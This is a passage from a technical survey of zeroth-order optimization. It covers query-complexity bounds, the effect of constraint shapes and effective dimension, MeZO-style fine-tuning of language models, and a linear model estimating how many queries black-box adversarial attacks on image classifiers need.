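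With exact values there is no noise to average out, but each value gives at most one exact linear measurement of the current hidden direction, so a stage takes on the order of d queries. If LΔ is at most M², the resulting lower bound is of order d·LΔ/ε², which matches the upper bound for smooth functions. Like the convex bounds for exact values, it covers randomized methods.

The next table gives the best known orders with all other constants set to 1. The lower bounds assume a sufficiently large d and, for functions with kinks, ε ≤ δ.

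| Function and goal | Values | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, small gradient | Exact | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Smooth, small gradient | Paired | d/ε⁴ | d/ε⁴ |
| Kinks, Goldstein stationary | Exact | d/(δε³) | d/(δε) |
| Kinks, Goldstein stationary | Paired | d/(δε³) | d/(δε³) |

For exact values of functions with kinks, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of 1/ε². Randomness is essential in that case, since deterministic methods need a number of exact values exponential in d, according to a 2026 result by Ding and Yuan that Xia and Yuan cite. Randomized gradient methods have bounds that don't depend on d, but Jordan, Kornowski and colleagues proved in *Deterministic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) that deterministic methods need at least on the order of d queries even with gradients.

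### What a small gradient means for an attacker

An attacker needs to change the label, and a small gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The label can change long before the method reaches a point where the gradient is small.

A flat point can also be useless. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the correct label's raw score minus the other's. At s = 12 the probability is 0.999994, and the difference between the two probabilities changes by only about 0.000012 per unit of s. If s changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the original image already satisfies ε = 0.01 before the attacker makes any queries. The attacker can avoid this problem by minimizing the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which equals s, if the service reports enough digits.

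Other flat points are saddle points, where the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. *Escaping Saddle Points in Zeroth-order Optimization* (Ren, Tang and Li, 2023) shows that a two-point method can escape them if it adds a small random push to every step. With exact function values, the method needs on the order of d/ε^2.5 queries, up to logarithmic factors, or d/ε² if the function curves strongly downwards in some direction at every saddle point. The query count therefore still grows linearly with d for this stronger goal. The proof requires the curvature to change gradually, which rules out functions with kinks. The method may also still stop at a local minimum where the classifier's answer is correct.

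The guarantees in this section also assume that the method can move anywhere. When an attacker has a perturbation budget, the best permitted image may lie on the edge of the allowed set, where the gradient can be large.

For a smooth loss, the size of the gradient during optimization is more informative than its size at the end. If the gradient's length stays at least s until the loss reaches zero, and the budget never limits the steps, a two-point method lowers the loss by at least s²/(2L(d + 2)) per step on average. It therefore needs about 2(d + 2)Lℓ/s² steps to bring a loss of ℓ down to zero. None of these theorems guarantees that a classifier's gradient stays that large.

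## How do the shape of the constraint set and hidden structure change the cost?

The number of queries can be almost independent of d or grow as d², depending on the shape of the feasible set. The earlier bounds measure distance by the Euclidean radius R and let the function curve equally in every direction. The problem is easier if, in most directions, the set is narrow or the function is nearly flat. It is harder if the only limit is on each variable separately, as is usual in image attacks.

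Two other measures of size describe these shapes. The **ℓ1 norm** ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the **ℓ∞ norm** ‖x‖∞ is the largest of those absolute values. In three dimensions, the points with ‖x‖₁ ≤ R form an octahedron, and those with ‖x‖∞ ≤ R form a cube.

### Why an ℓ1 ball can be cheap

Suppose an investor divides money among d investments. The fractions x₁, …, x_d are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the feasible points form one face of the ℓ1 ball of radius 1.

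*Mirror descent* is a version of gradient descent that measures distance in a way suited to the set. For shares, it multiplies each xⱼ by exp(−ηvⱼ), where v is the gradient or an estimate of it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from equal shares, its average error after k steps is at most

log(d)/(ηk) + (η/2)·E‖v‖∞².

This bound contains the largest coordinate of v, whereas the bound for subgradient descent contains its Euclidean length. The difference matters a lot for a two-point estimate. Suppose u is a vector of random plus and minus ones and μ is practically zero, so that v = ⟨g, u⟩u. Every coordinate of v has the same size, |⟨g, u⟩|. On average, the squared Euclidean length of v is d‖g‖², but the square of its largest coordinate is only ‖g‖².

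If f is M-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, the best step size gives an error of M√(2·log(d)/k), so reaching ε takes **2·log(d)·M²/ε²** steps. For d = 10,000, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 184,000 steps, compared with the two-point bound of 100 million for a Euclidean ball of radius 1.

Directions drawn from a sphere work almost as well because, as Gasnikov and colleagues explain, the largest coordinate of a Gaussian vector is only about √(2·log d), while its length is about √d. For the symmetric estimate, Shamir proves a guarantee of order log²(d)·M²/ε² that also covers functions with kinks.

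### Lipschitz in which norm?

Duchi and colleagues also study the ℓ1 ball but find that the number of queries is still nearly proportional to d. The two results are compatible because they hold under different assumptions about the function.

Duchi and colleagues assume that f is Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm, meaning that its value changes by at most M₁‖x − y‖₁ between points x and y. No coordinate of the gradient can then exceed M₁ in absolute value, so the gradient's Euclidean length can be as large as √d·M₁. Substituting M = √d·M₁ into the guarantee above gives 2d·log(d)·M₁²/ε² steps, while mirror descent with true gradients needs only 2·log(d)·M₁²/ε².

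For example, let f(x) = ⟨a, x⟩, where a has 10,000 entries. If one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, then M and M₁ are both 1. If every entry is 1 or −1, M₁ is still 1 but M is 100.

Under the weaker assumption, the factor of d is unavoidable if the function is sampled at random, because each pair of values again reveals only two combinations of the d slopes. Duchi and colleagues prove that the error after k ≥ d pairs is at least

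(M₁R/24)·√(d/(k·log(3d)))

in the worst case. This matches the upper bound up to logarithms and constants, but the constants are large. With d = 10,000, M₁ = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bounds allow anything from about 17,000 to 2 billion pairs.

### Smooth functions on an ℓ1 ball

If f is L-smooth in the Euclidean norm and has a minimizer in the ℓ1 ball of radius R, an accelerated method needs on the order of √d·√(LR²/ε) queries, up to logarithms. For a Euclidean ball, the dimension factor is d instead of √d.

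In Nesterov's analysis, the accelerated method's short and long steps each contribute a factor of about d to the smoothness constant, which becomes d²L. On an ℓ1 ball, the long step can use mirror descent, which replaces its factor of d with a logarithm. The short step must still be about d times smaller than a gradient step, so the constant is about dL. The query cost scales with the square root of this constant, and therefore grows as about √d.

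At low accuracy, plain mirror descent is better. Since ‖g‖² is at most 2L times the current error, the bound for shares gives an average error of at most 4L·log(d)/k with random signs and step size 1/(2L). Reaching error ε therefore takes 4L·log(d)/ε steps, which grows only logarithmically with d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best guarantee for an ℓ1 ball is then of order min{LR²/ε, √d·√(LR²/ε)}. The two terms are equal at ε = LR²/d.

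The table gives orders for an ℓ1 ball of radius 1, with the relevant Lipschitz or smoothness constant equal to 1. It omits logarithms.

| Assumption | With gradients | With function values |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, Euclidean norm | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Lipschitz, ℓ1 norm | 1/ε² | d/ε² |
| Smooth, Euclidean norm | 1/√ε | min{1/ε, √d/√ε} |

### Lower bounds from the ball inside

Dorn and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for exact values and Euclidean assumptions. The largest Euclidean ball inside an ℓ1 ball of radius R has radius only R/√d. Any smooth function with a minimizer in this smaller ball also has a minimizer in the ℓ1 ball, so the Euclidean lower bound applies with R/√d in place of R:

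d·√(L(R/√d)²/ε) = √d·√(LR²/ε).

With constants, the bound is √d·√(LR²/ε)/4096 for ε between LR²/d³ and LR²/(32d). For larger ε, using only m ≈ LR²/(32ε) of the coordinates gives a lower bound of about LR²/(102ε), which matches plain mirror descent apart from the logarithm and constants.

For Lipschitz functions, the same substitution cancels the factor of d, turning dM²R²/ε² into M²R²/ε². This lower bound holds, up to logarithmic factors, for small ε down to about MR/d.

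Dorn and colleagues also treat the ℓp balls with p between 1 and 2, which lie between the octahedron and the Euclidean ball. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |xⱼ|^p. If q is defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, the dimension factor is d^(2/q) for Lipschitz functions and d^(1/2 + 1/q) for smooth ones. For example, p = 4/3 gives q = 4, so the factors are d^(1/2) and d^(3/4).

### A separate limit on every pixel

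Image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel value. With a budget of τ, the permitted images form a cube, and the furthest one is at a Euclidean distance of **τ√d** from the original. Substituting R = τ√d into the bounds for Lipschitz functions gives

- dM²τ²/ε² steps for a gradient method,
- d²M²τ²/ε² steps for a two-point method.

The total therefore grows as d². One factor of d comes from the size of the cube, and gradient methods have it too. The other comes from using function values instead of gradients.

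The table uses τ = 0.01, M = 1 and ε = 0.01 and assumes that M stays the same as d grows.

| d | Furthest image τ√d | Gradient steps | Two-point steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For convex objectives sampled at random, no method can improve the order of these two-point counts. Duchi and colleagues use the hidden signs from the section on sampled objectives to prove that any method's worst-case error on the cube is at least Gτd/(12√k) after k ≥ d pairs. Reaching error ε therefore takes at least d²G²τ²/(144ε²) pairs. With full gradients, the minimax error is smaller by a factor of √d, so the number of samples grows with d rather than d². A different measure of distance would not improve the order here, because the ordinary Euclidean method already attains the optimal one.

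A trained classifier usually returns exact scores, which that theorem does not cover. A more general theorem by Dorn and colleagues leads to the same power of d. The cube contains only a ball of radius τ, but the theorem also allows projections of the cube onto fewer dimensions. By a theorem of Kashin, a random projection onto d/2 dimensions contains a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of τ√d. Applying the Lipschitz lower bound in those d/2 dimensions gives a bound of order d²M²τ²/ε², up to logarithms, for ε between about Mτ and a small multiple of Mτ√d. For smooth functions, the same argument gives d^(3/2)·√(Lτ²/ε), and gradient methods also incur √d of the d^(3/2) factor.

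### Curvature in a few directions

Structure in the function can offset these query costs. Let f be a convex quadratic with Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, are the curvatures of f along d perpendicular directions. Their sum is the trace, tr(H).

A two-point step moves x to x − η⟨g, u⟩u, where u is Gaussian. It changes f by exactly

−η⟨g, u⟩² + (η²/2)·⟨g, u⟩²·⟨u, Hu⟩.

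The average of ⟨g, u⟩² is ‖g‖², and the average of ⟨g, u⟩²⟨u, Hu⟩ is tr(H)‖g‖² + 2⟨g, Hg⟩, which is at most (tr(H) + 2λ₁)‖g‖². The best step size is therefore 1/(tr(H) + 2λ₁). Define the effective dimension as

**r = tr(H)/λ₁.**

The guaranteed expected decrease is then ‖g‖²/(2λ₁(r + 2)). The earlier analysis gave ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)), so r has replaced d.

The estimate is still about √d times as long as the gradient and almost perpendicular to it. But if f is nearly flat in most directions, most of the perpendicular movement barely changes f, so the method can take longer steps.

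| Eigenvalues | r for d = 10,000 | r for d = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, … | 199 | 1,999 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Ten equal, the rest zero | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, f depends on only ten unknown combinations of the variables. The two-point method then behaves exactly as it would with ten variables, without having to find the combinations. Coordinate differences still take d + 1 queries to estimate one gradient. Random directions are clearly better in this setting, a possibility Scheinberg had left open.

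A small r is consistent with the lower bounds for exact values, because the hard functions used to prove those bounds curve in a large share of directions. For example, the random matrices in Dorn and colleagues' proof have r of about d/4 when m is much smaller than d.

### Theorems with the trace in place of d

Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, turn this calculation into convergence guarantees. For a strongly convex quadratic with smallest eigenvalue α, they use the step size 1/(12·tr(H)). Each step then multiplies the expected error by at most

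1 − α/(24·tr(H)),

apart from terms that vanish with μ when values are exact. The method needs on the order of (tr(H)/α)·log(1/ε) steps, where Nesterov's bound has dλ₁/α.

In the strongly convex case, all d eigenvalues of H are at least α, so tr(H)/α is at least d. It is therefore misleading to call the result dimension-free in this case, as the paper does for linear regression, where tr(H) is at most the largest squared length of a data vector. The theorem can still greatly reduce the number of queries. With d = 1,000 and eigenvalues 1, 1/2, …, 1/1,000, tr(H)/α is about 7,500, while dλ₁/α is 1 million.

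Without strong convexity, their bound is of order tr(H)·D²/ε, up to a logarithm. Here D bounds the distance to a minimizer from any point where f is no higher than at the start. If the function has nearly flat directions, D can be much larger than the starting distance R, so some of the cost may reappear in D.

The dependence on the trace is also unavoidable in the worst case, at least at low accuracy. If a total curvature of tr(H) is spread evenly over m ≈ tr(H)·R²/(32ε) directions, and m is at most d, then Dorn and colleagues' basic lower bound of 5m/16 becomes about tr(H)·R²/(102ε) function values.

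Acceleration helps less when the eigenvalues decay. Yue and colleagues add momentum, so that each step continues part of the previous one, and obtain a bound of order

(√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)/√α

steps, up to logarithms. Square roots shrink more slowly than the eigenvalues themselves, so this sum stays bounded as d grows only if the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/i². In the example with 1,000 variables, the expression is about 1,950, compared with 31,600 for d·√(λ₁/α). The published constant, however, is 57,600. With constants included, the new guarantee is about 113 million steps for each factor of e in accuracy, and Nesterov's is about 127,000.

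For convex functions that aren't quadratic, d comes back. If the Hessian changes gradually, their method needs on the order of

(√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)·D/√ε + d·ε^(−2/7)

queries, with the other constants in the second term set to 1. The sum of square roots here is the largest value that it takes anywhere. Compared with the usual d/√ε, the second term is smaller by a factor of only 2.7 at ε = 0.01 and about 32 at ε = 10⁻⁷.

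### Adaptive step sizes

Many practical methods estimate the gradient from slopes along a batch of random directions, then divide the estimate by the standard deviation of the batch's function values. Ye and Luo (2026) prove in *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?* that, with high probability, this standard deviation is roughly proportional to the gradient's length. Dividing by it therefore keeps the step length roughly constant, whether the function is steep or nearly flat.

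Their guarantee covers nonconvex functions and lets the curvature grow with the gradient, so a function can be very steep far from the solution. A fixed method would need steps short enough for the steepest region. In the theorem, H is a matrix that limits the curvature in each direction, and k is the batch size up to a logarithmic factor. Finding a gradient of length at most ε takes on the order of

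λ₁/ε² + tr(H)/(kε²) steps and (kλ₁ + tr(H))/ε² queries,

leaving out logarithms and other constants. The dimension enters only through the trace and the limit on the smoothing radius.

Suppose λ₁ = 1, tr(H) = 100 and ε = 0.1. Increasing k from 4 to 100 reduces the steps from 2,600 to 200 but raises the queries from 10,400 to 20,000.

### Sparse gradients

A gradient is sparse if only s of its d entries are nonzero. The slope along a random direction gives one linear equation in those entries. Compressed sensing can recover a sparse vector from about s·log d such equations, without knowing in advance which entries are nonzero. For s = 10 and d = 10,000, s·log d is about 92, while coordinate differences need 10,001 function values.

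*Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization in High Dimensions* (Wang, Du and others, 2018) applies this idea. For convex functions with sparse gradients, its bound replaces the factor of d with s·log d, according to a comparison in *From Cursed to Competitive* (Farzin, Braun and Shames, 2026).

The plain two-point method does not benefit from sparsity in a single gradient, since its estimate has a mean squared length of (d + 2)‖g‖² whichever entries are nonzero. It benefits if the same few variables matter throughout, because the function then curves only in those directions. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi proved a rate for this case that does not depend on d.

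### Fine-tuning language models

MeZO, which Malladi, Gao and others introduced in 2023, appears to be a striking exception to the factor of d. It fine-tunes a language model by changing all its parameters along one random direction and comparing the loss at two points. It only runs the model forwards, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. *DPZERO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that this allows fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on a single 80-gigabyte processor. With gradient-based fine-tuning, models above 6.7 billion parameters did not fit, even when only a small set of parameters was trained.

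MeZO's results were competitive with those of gradient-based fine-tuning, which would have been impossible if it were slower by a factor of 30 billion. Malladi and others proposed a small effective dimension as the explanation. They assume that, near the current parameters, a matrix H with tr(H) ≤ rλ₁ bounds the curvature of the loss. In the limit of small μ, the slowdown relative to gradient descent then depends on r instead of the number of parameters. The quadratic calculation above gives the same result, with a slowdown factor of about r + 2 for one direction and (r + m + 1)/m for an average over m directions.

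They also credit pretraining and prompts. A pretrained model already has most of the abilities the task needs. A prompt turns the task into the kind of text prediction the model was trained on, for instance by adding "It was" to a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". Fine-tuning then only has to make a small adjustment.

Some evidence suggests that these adjustments are low-dimensional. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, was fine-tuned within a subspace of about 200 dimensions. But this doesn't establish that r is small. A good solution may exist in a small subspace while the loss still curves slightly in all the other directions, and the trace adds up those curvatures. If each of the 355 million directions had one millionth of the largest curvature, together they would contribute 355 to r.

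Ye and Luo report that an adaptive method by Dang and others (2025) needed far fewer queries than MeZO, and they prove a theorem that bounds the number of queries such methods need in terms of the trace. In their 2026 survey, however, Gasnikov and colleagues still describe the role of effective dimension in MeZO as a research hypothesis rather than a consequence of the known bounds.

A low effective dimension also may not help if the method adds noise in every direction. Zhang and colleagues show this for differentially private training, which adds random noise so that no one can tell whether a particular example was in the data. Adding the noise to the full gradient estimate gives an error bound proportional to d√r. The random direction contains no private information, so their DPZERO method adds noise only to the measured slope, which is a single number. This reduces the factor to √r, apart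 from logarithms of d. In their experiments on the language models RoBERTa and OPT, privacy reduced performance only slightly, even for large models.

### Can the dimension disappear from the number of iterations?

Farzin and colleagues argue that, in expectation, zeroth-order methods need no more iterations than the corresponding gradient methods. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the claim is about iterations rather than queries, and about the average position over many runs rather than the result of a single run.

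Their method estimates the gradient from t random directions per step, using 2t queries. They follow the average of the current point over all random choices. For an L-smooth, α-strongly convex function and step size h, this average point moves as in gradient descent, with an extra perturbation of at most

hμL(d + 3)^(3/2)/2 + hL·√(2hσ²/(t(α − 2L²h))).

Here σ² is an assumed upper bound on the variance of a single estimate. The average point approaches a neighbourhood of the minimizer at the same rate as gradient descent, and the size of the neighbourhood depends on the perturbation.

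The first term contains d explicitly, but a small enough μ makes it negligible when function values are exact. The second term depends on d through σ², because the variance of a Gaussian estimate is (d + 1)‖g‖² as μ approaches zero. Keeping the second term fixed as d grows therefore requires increasing t in proportion to d or reducing the step size.

For example, let d = 10,000, L = α = 1 and h = 0.1, and suppose gradients have length up to 1, so σ is about 100. With one direction per step, the bound on the perturbation is about 5 and the guaranteed neighbourhood has a radius of about 50, although the starting point is only 1 away from the minimizer. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 250,000 directions per step, whereas coordinate differences measure the whole gradient with 10,001 values.

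The average point can also converge while individual runs diverge. On f(x) = ½‖x‖² with d = 1,000 and step size 0.1, a two-point step with one direction multiplies the average point by 0.9, exactly as gradient descent does. But it multiplies the expected squared distance to the minimizer by 10.8, and practically every step moves the method further away. Assuming a fixed σ² rules out such growth, but the user has to choose t and h so that the assumption holds. Here, the expected squared distance shrinks only if t is at least 53. With t = 1,001, it shrinks by a factor of 0.82 per step, close to gradient descent's 0.81.

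Shrinking the step size slows the gradient method used for comparison. Farzin and colleagues test a quadratic with d = 1,000, using one direction per step and step sizes from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁷. The zeroth-order method diverges when the step is too large and follows gradient descent closely when it is small. But gradient descent could use a step of 0.005 on this function, 50,000 times the smallest step tested.

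They also train networks with 12,577 to 201,217 parameters to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using ten directions per step. The zeroth-order method needs 0.99 to 1.05 times as many iterations as gradient descent to come within 20% of gradient descent's final loss. This is a very weak test, because a classifier that gives both digits a probability of one half already meets the 20% criterion. Its loss is 0.693, and the final losses are between 0.65 and 0.69.

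Another, more informative experiment of theirs uses 100,609 parameters, seven directions per step and a step size of 0.001. The zeroth-order methods reach the same 99.4% test accuracy as the gradient methods and take about four times as long. Effective dimension could explain this. By the quadratic calculation, averaging seven directions lowers the expected loss at this step size if tr(H) + 8λ₁ is below 14,000, regardless of the number of parameters.

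Farzin and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of function evaluations may still depend on the dimension in the worst case.

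## What do the bounds predict for an attack on a million-pixel image?

For an image with a million colour pixels, a worst-case bound predicts nearly a million queries. A simple linear model of the classifier can predict far fewer, because its prediction depends on d/s² instead of d, where s is the ratio of the perturbation budget to the smallest budget that an attacker who sees the gradient would need. With s = 30, the model predicts about 3,300 queries.

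### Image sizes and the worst-case floor

| Image | d | One gradient by coordinate differences, d + 1 | Worst-case floor, 5d/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 785 | 245 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 3,073 | 960 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 150,529 | 47,040 |
| One million pixels, colour | 3,000,000 | 3,000,001 | 937,500 |

The last column comes from the lower bound by Dorn and colleagues for exact values. The bound applies when the accuracy ε is at most LR²/32 and the method must succeed with probability at least ⅔ on every convex L-smooth function with a minimizer within distance R of the starting point. For convex functions with kinks, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that grows faster at high accuracy, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no number for a particular image.

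The lower bound comes from a quadratic function that curves equally in every direction and has a hidden minimum. On this function, m queries can remove at most a fraction m/d of the starting error on average. The starting error is LR²/2, so reaching an accuracy of LR²/32 means removing 15/16 of it.

An attack on a real classifier may need far fewer queries than the floor:

- The attacker faces one given classifier, not the hardest function in a class. For any single function, there is a method that needs no queries at all, namely the one that always returns that function's minimizer. The bound measures the cost of not knowing which function one faces, so an attacker who knows something about the classifier in advance may need fewer queries.
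- The attacker only has to change the label, not get close to the minimum. Even in the bowl with d = 3 million, removing 1% of the starting error takes only about 30,000 queries.
- A classifier's scores are not convex in the pixels. The worst nonconvex function is at least as hard as the worst convex one, but the theorem gives no floor for a particular nonconvex function.

### A linear model of the attack

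Let ℓ be the attacker's loss at the original image, meaning the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Suppose the loss is nearly linear around the image, with gradient g. A change δ to the image then changes the loss by ⟨g, δ⟩, and the label changes once the loss falls below zero.

Start with an ℓ2 budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ τ. A white-box attacker, who sees the gradient, moves straight against it and lowers the loss by τ‖g‖. Define

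s = τ‖g‖/ℓ.

If s = 5, the white-box attack lowers the loss five times as far as necessary, and a fifth of the budget would have been enough.

A black-box attacker measures the slopes along m random directions, combines them into an estimate v of the gradient g, and moves the image a distance τ in the direction −v. This lowers the loss by τ‖g‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and g, which is a fraction cos θ of the white-box gain τ‖g‖. If v is the projection of g onto the span of the m directions, this fraction is about √(m/d) (see the section on two-point estimates).

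With 1,000 random directions, the model gives:

| Image | Fraction of the white-box gain | s needed for success |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 0.08 | 12 |
| One million pixels, colour | 0.02 | 55 |

Averaging the separate estimates instead lowers the first fraction to 0.50 and barely changes the other two.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers with linear scores. Within a random m-dimensional subspace, the smallest change that alters the label is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest such change in the full space. They tested this on four trained networks with white-box searches. Averaged over 1,000 images per network, the smallest change within the subspace was at most about 10% longer than the formula predicts, even when m was d/100. These tests support the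 geometry of the model but did not measure the number of queries.

The model also applies only if the boundary between two labels is fairly flat, because a black-box attack moves the image mostly parallel to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to curved boundaries if the radius of curvature is large enough. For an attack that just succeeds, their condition requires a radius of at least about 5s times the budget. With s = 30, that is 150 times as far as the attacker may move the image.

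### When every input has its own limit

Under an ℓ∞ budget of τ, the white-box attacker moves every input by τ against the sign of its gradient entry. This lowers the loss by τ‖g‖₁, so s becomes τ‖g‖₁/ℓ. The black-box attacker does the same with the signs of v.

If the entries of g and v look like correlated Gaussian numbers, the black-box attack again keeps the fraction cos θ. Each entry of g is then the matching entry of v times a factor proportional to cos θ, plus an independent remainder. The remainders are as likely to help as to hurt, so they average out, and the gain is also proportional to cos θ.

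For other gradients and small cos θ, the fraction is about

0.8 · cos θ · √d‖g‖/‖g‖₁.

This is lowest, at 0.8·cos θ, when all entries have the same size, and higher when the gradient is concentrated on a few inputs. For example, if only 1% of the entries are nonzero and these have equal size, using 1,000 directions keeps about 15% of the white-box gain on the million-pixel image, instead of 2%.

Measuring inputs one at a time works much worse under this budget. An attacker who knows the slopes of m randomly chosen inputs can choose the right sign only for those, and so gets a fraction m/d of the gain. For 1,000 inputs out of 3 million, that is 0.03%.

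In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by restricting white-box attacks to random subsets of the inputs. They tested two small networks and a larger one trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the success rate depended almost entirely on the budget times m/d. Under an ℓ2 budget, it depended on the budget times √(m/d), as the linear model predicts.

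### The number of directions is about d/s²

The black-box attack succeeds in the model if s·√(m/d) is at least 1. It therefore needs about

**d/s²**

random directions. All the slopes can share the value at the original image, so the number of queries is only slightly higher. This is a model calculation, not a theorem about classifiers.

| s | 32 × 32, colour | 224 × 224, colour | One million pixels, colour |
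|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 37,632 | 750,000 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,505 | 30,000 |
| 30 | 3 | 167 | 3,333 |

The prediction falls below the worst-case floor of 5d/16 once s exceeds 1.8.

Taking many small steps doesn't change the result when the loss is linear, because the gradient is the same everywhere. A two-point method that moves after every measurement ends up in the same place as one that averages all its estimates before moving. Under an ℓ2 budget, no other method does better on average if the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, because the projection is then the best estimate of the gradient from m slopes. An attacker who can guess roughly where the gradient points may need to measure fewer slopes.

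An ℓ∞ attack also takes d/s² queries if the gradient's entries look Gaussian, which is 3,333 queries for the million-pixel image with s = 30. Measuring one input at a time would take d/s queries, or 100,000 for the same image.

The effect of image size now depends on how s changes with d. If s stays at 10, enlarging the image from 224 × 224 to a million pixels raises the count from 1,505 to 30,000. But if s grows as √d, s rises from 10 to about 45 and the count stays at 1,505.

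### Does s grow as √d?

The budget is one reason to expect this growth, because a fixed limit on the change to each input allows a total ℓ2 change proportional to √d. If the starting loss and the gradient's length stay the same, s therefore grows as √d.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that for many networks before training, the gradient's length stays the same as the input dimension grows. For a single unit that adds up d inputs, the usual initialization keeps the output at a normal size by using random weights of typical size 1/√d. An attacker who changes every input by τ in the worst direction changes the output by about d · τ/√d = τ√d. The theorem extends this to networks with many layers of ReLU units, but not to networks with shortcut connections between layers.

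Training could change this scaling, so they also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the images to up to 256 × 256 by copying pixels, which multiplies d by 64 and √d by 8. After ordinary training, networks for larger images were easier to fool, and the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew in proportion to √d, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks.

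The growth weakened when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. It broke down when that training was strong enough, at about the point where accuracy on normal images began to fall. If s doesn't grow at all, d/s² increases in proportion to d, or 64-fold in this experiment.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, explain why s doesn't have to grow on enlarged images. Copying each pixel into a block of b × b identical pixels multiplies the image's ℓ2 norm by b. They prove that the smallest ℓ2 change that can fool every possible classifier also grows by exactly a factor of b. The budget grows by the same factor, so enlargement doesn't necessarily give the attacker an advantage.

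Their experiments used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Ordinarily trained classifiers became much easier to fool as the images grew. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 change needed to fool a classifier doubled each time the side length doubled, which keeps s constant.

Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copying pixels cannot add. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore shrank large images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained separate classifiers for each size and measured the mean squared change per input that a white-box attack needs to fool 90% of the correctly classified images.

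For a fixed budget per input, s² is inversely proportional to this mean squared change. When images grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side, d grows 39-fold, so the mean squared change should fall 39-fold if s grows as √d. The table shows the observed change and what it implies for d/s². The first three rows compare the most robust classifier at each size.

| Task and classifier | Mean squared change falls by a factor of | d/s² is multiplied by |
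|---|---|---|
| 30 kinds of food, most robust | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 15 kinds of vegetable seed, most robust | 15 | 2.5 |
| Which of ten AI generators made the image, most robust | 23 | 1.7 |
| Same generator task, ResNet50 without a defence | 132 | 0.3 |

For the most robust classifiers, s grows more slowly than √d, so the model predicts that the number of queries rises with image size, but much more slowly than d. For the undefended network in the last row, it predicts that attacking a larger image takes fewer queries.

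Geometry alone would force s to grow if the images of each class were spread widely enough over the cube of possible images. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over the cube. Shafahi and colleagues bound the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance r. In the corrected form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, this probability is at least

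1 − U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

as long as the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube. With U = 1 and r = 1, it is above 99% for any d. On a million-pixel image, a change of length 1 is only about 0.0006 per input on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real images are far more concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class in a box and found that the box's volume shrinks at least exponentially with d, which makes U very large. For the small changes that fool real classifiers, the bound is then negative and therefore uninformative. They leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from the images or from the networks.

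### An enlarged image adds pixels but no useful directions

Suppose a service accepts 896 × 896 colour images but shrinks them to 224 × 224 by averaging each 4 × 4 block. The attacker can change 2,408,448 values instead of 150,528. The loss still depends only on the 150,528 block averages, so the extra pixels add no directions that affect it.

An attacker who knows about the shrinking can change all 16 values in a block by the same amount. The attack is then the same as on the small image, and with s = 10 it needs about 1,505 directions.

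An attacker who draws separate noise for every pixel needs about 24,000 queries. White-box attacks are no stronger than before, so s is still 10, but d is 16 times as large. The service averages each block, which cancels most of the noise, so only 1/16 of the noise's squared length reaches the classifier, while all of it counts towards the ℓ2 budget. The cancellation has the same effect under an ℓ∞ budget.

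This differs from the earlier result that a two-point method isn't slowed by directions in which the function is flat. That result assumed the method could move freely in those directions, which an attacker with a budget can't do.

The number of directions also depends on how the service shrinks the image. If it keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15, the noise in the kept pixels no longer cancels. With the same budget per input, an attacker who doesn't know about the shrinking again needs only about 1,505 directions. Under an ℓ2 budget, this is because s rises to 40, since a white-box attacker can use the whole budget on the kept pixels. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is because changing the ignored pixels doesn't reduce how much the kept ones can change.

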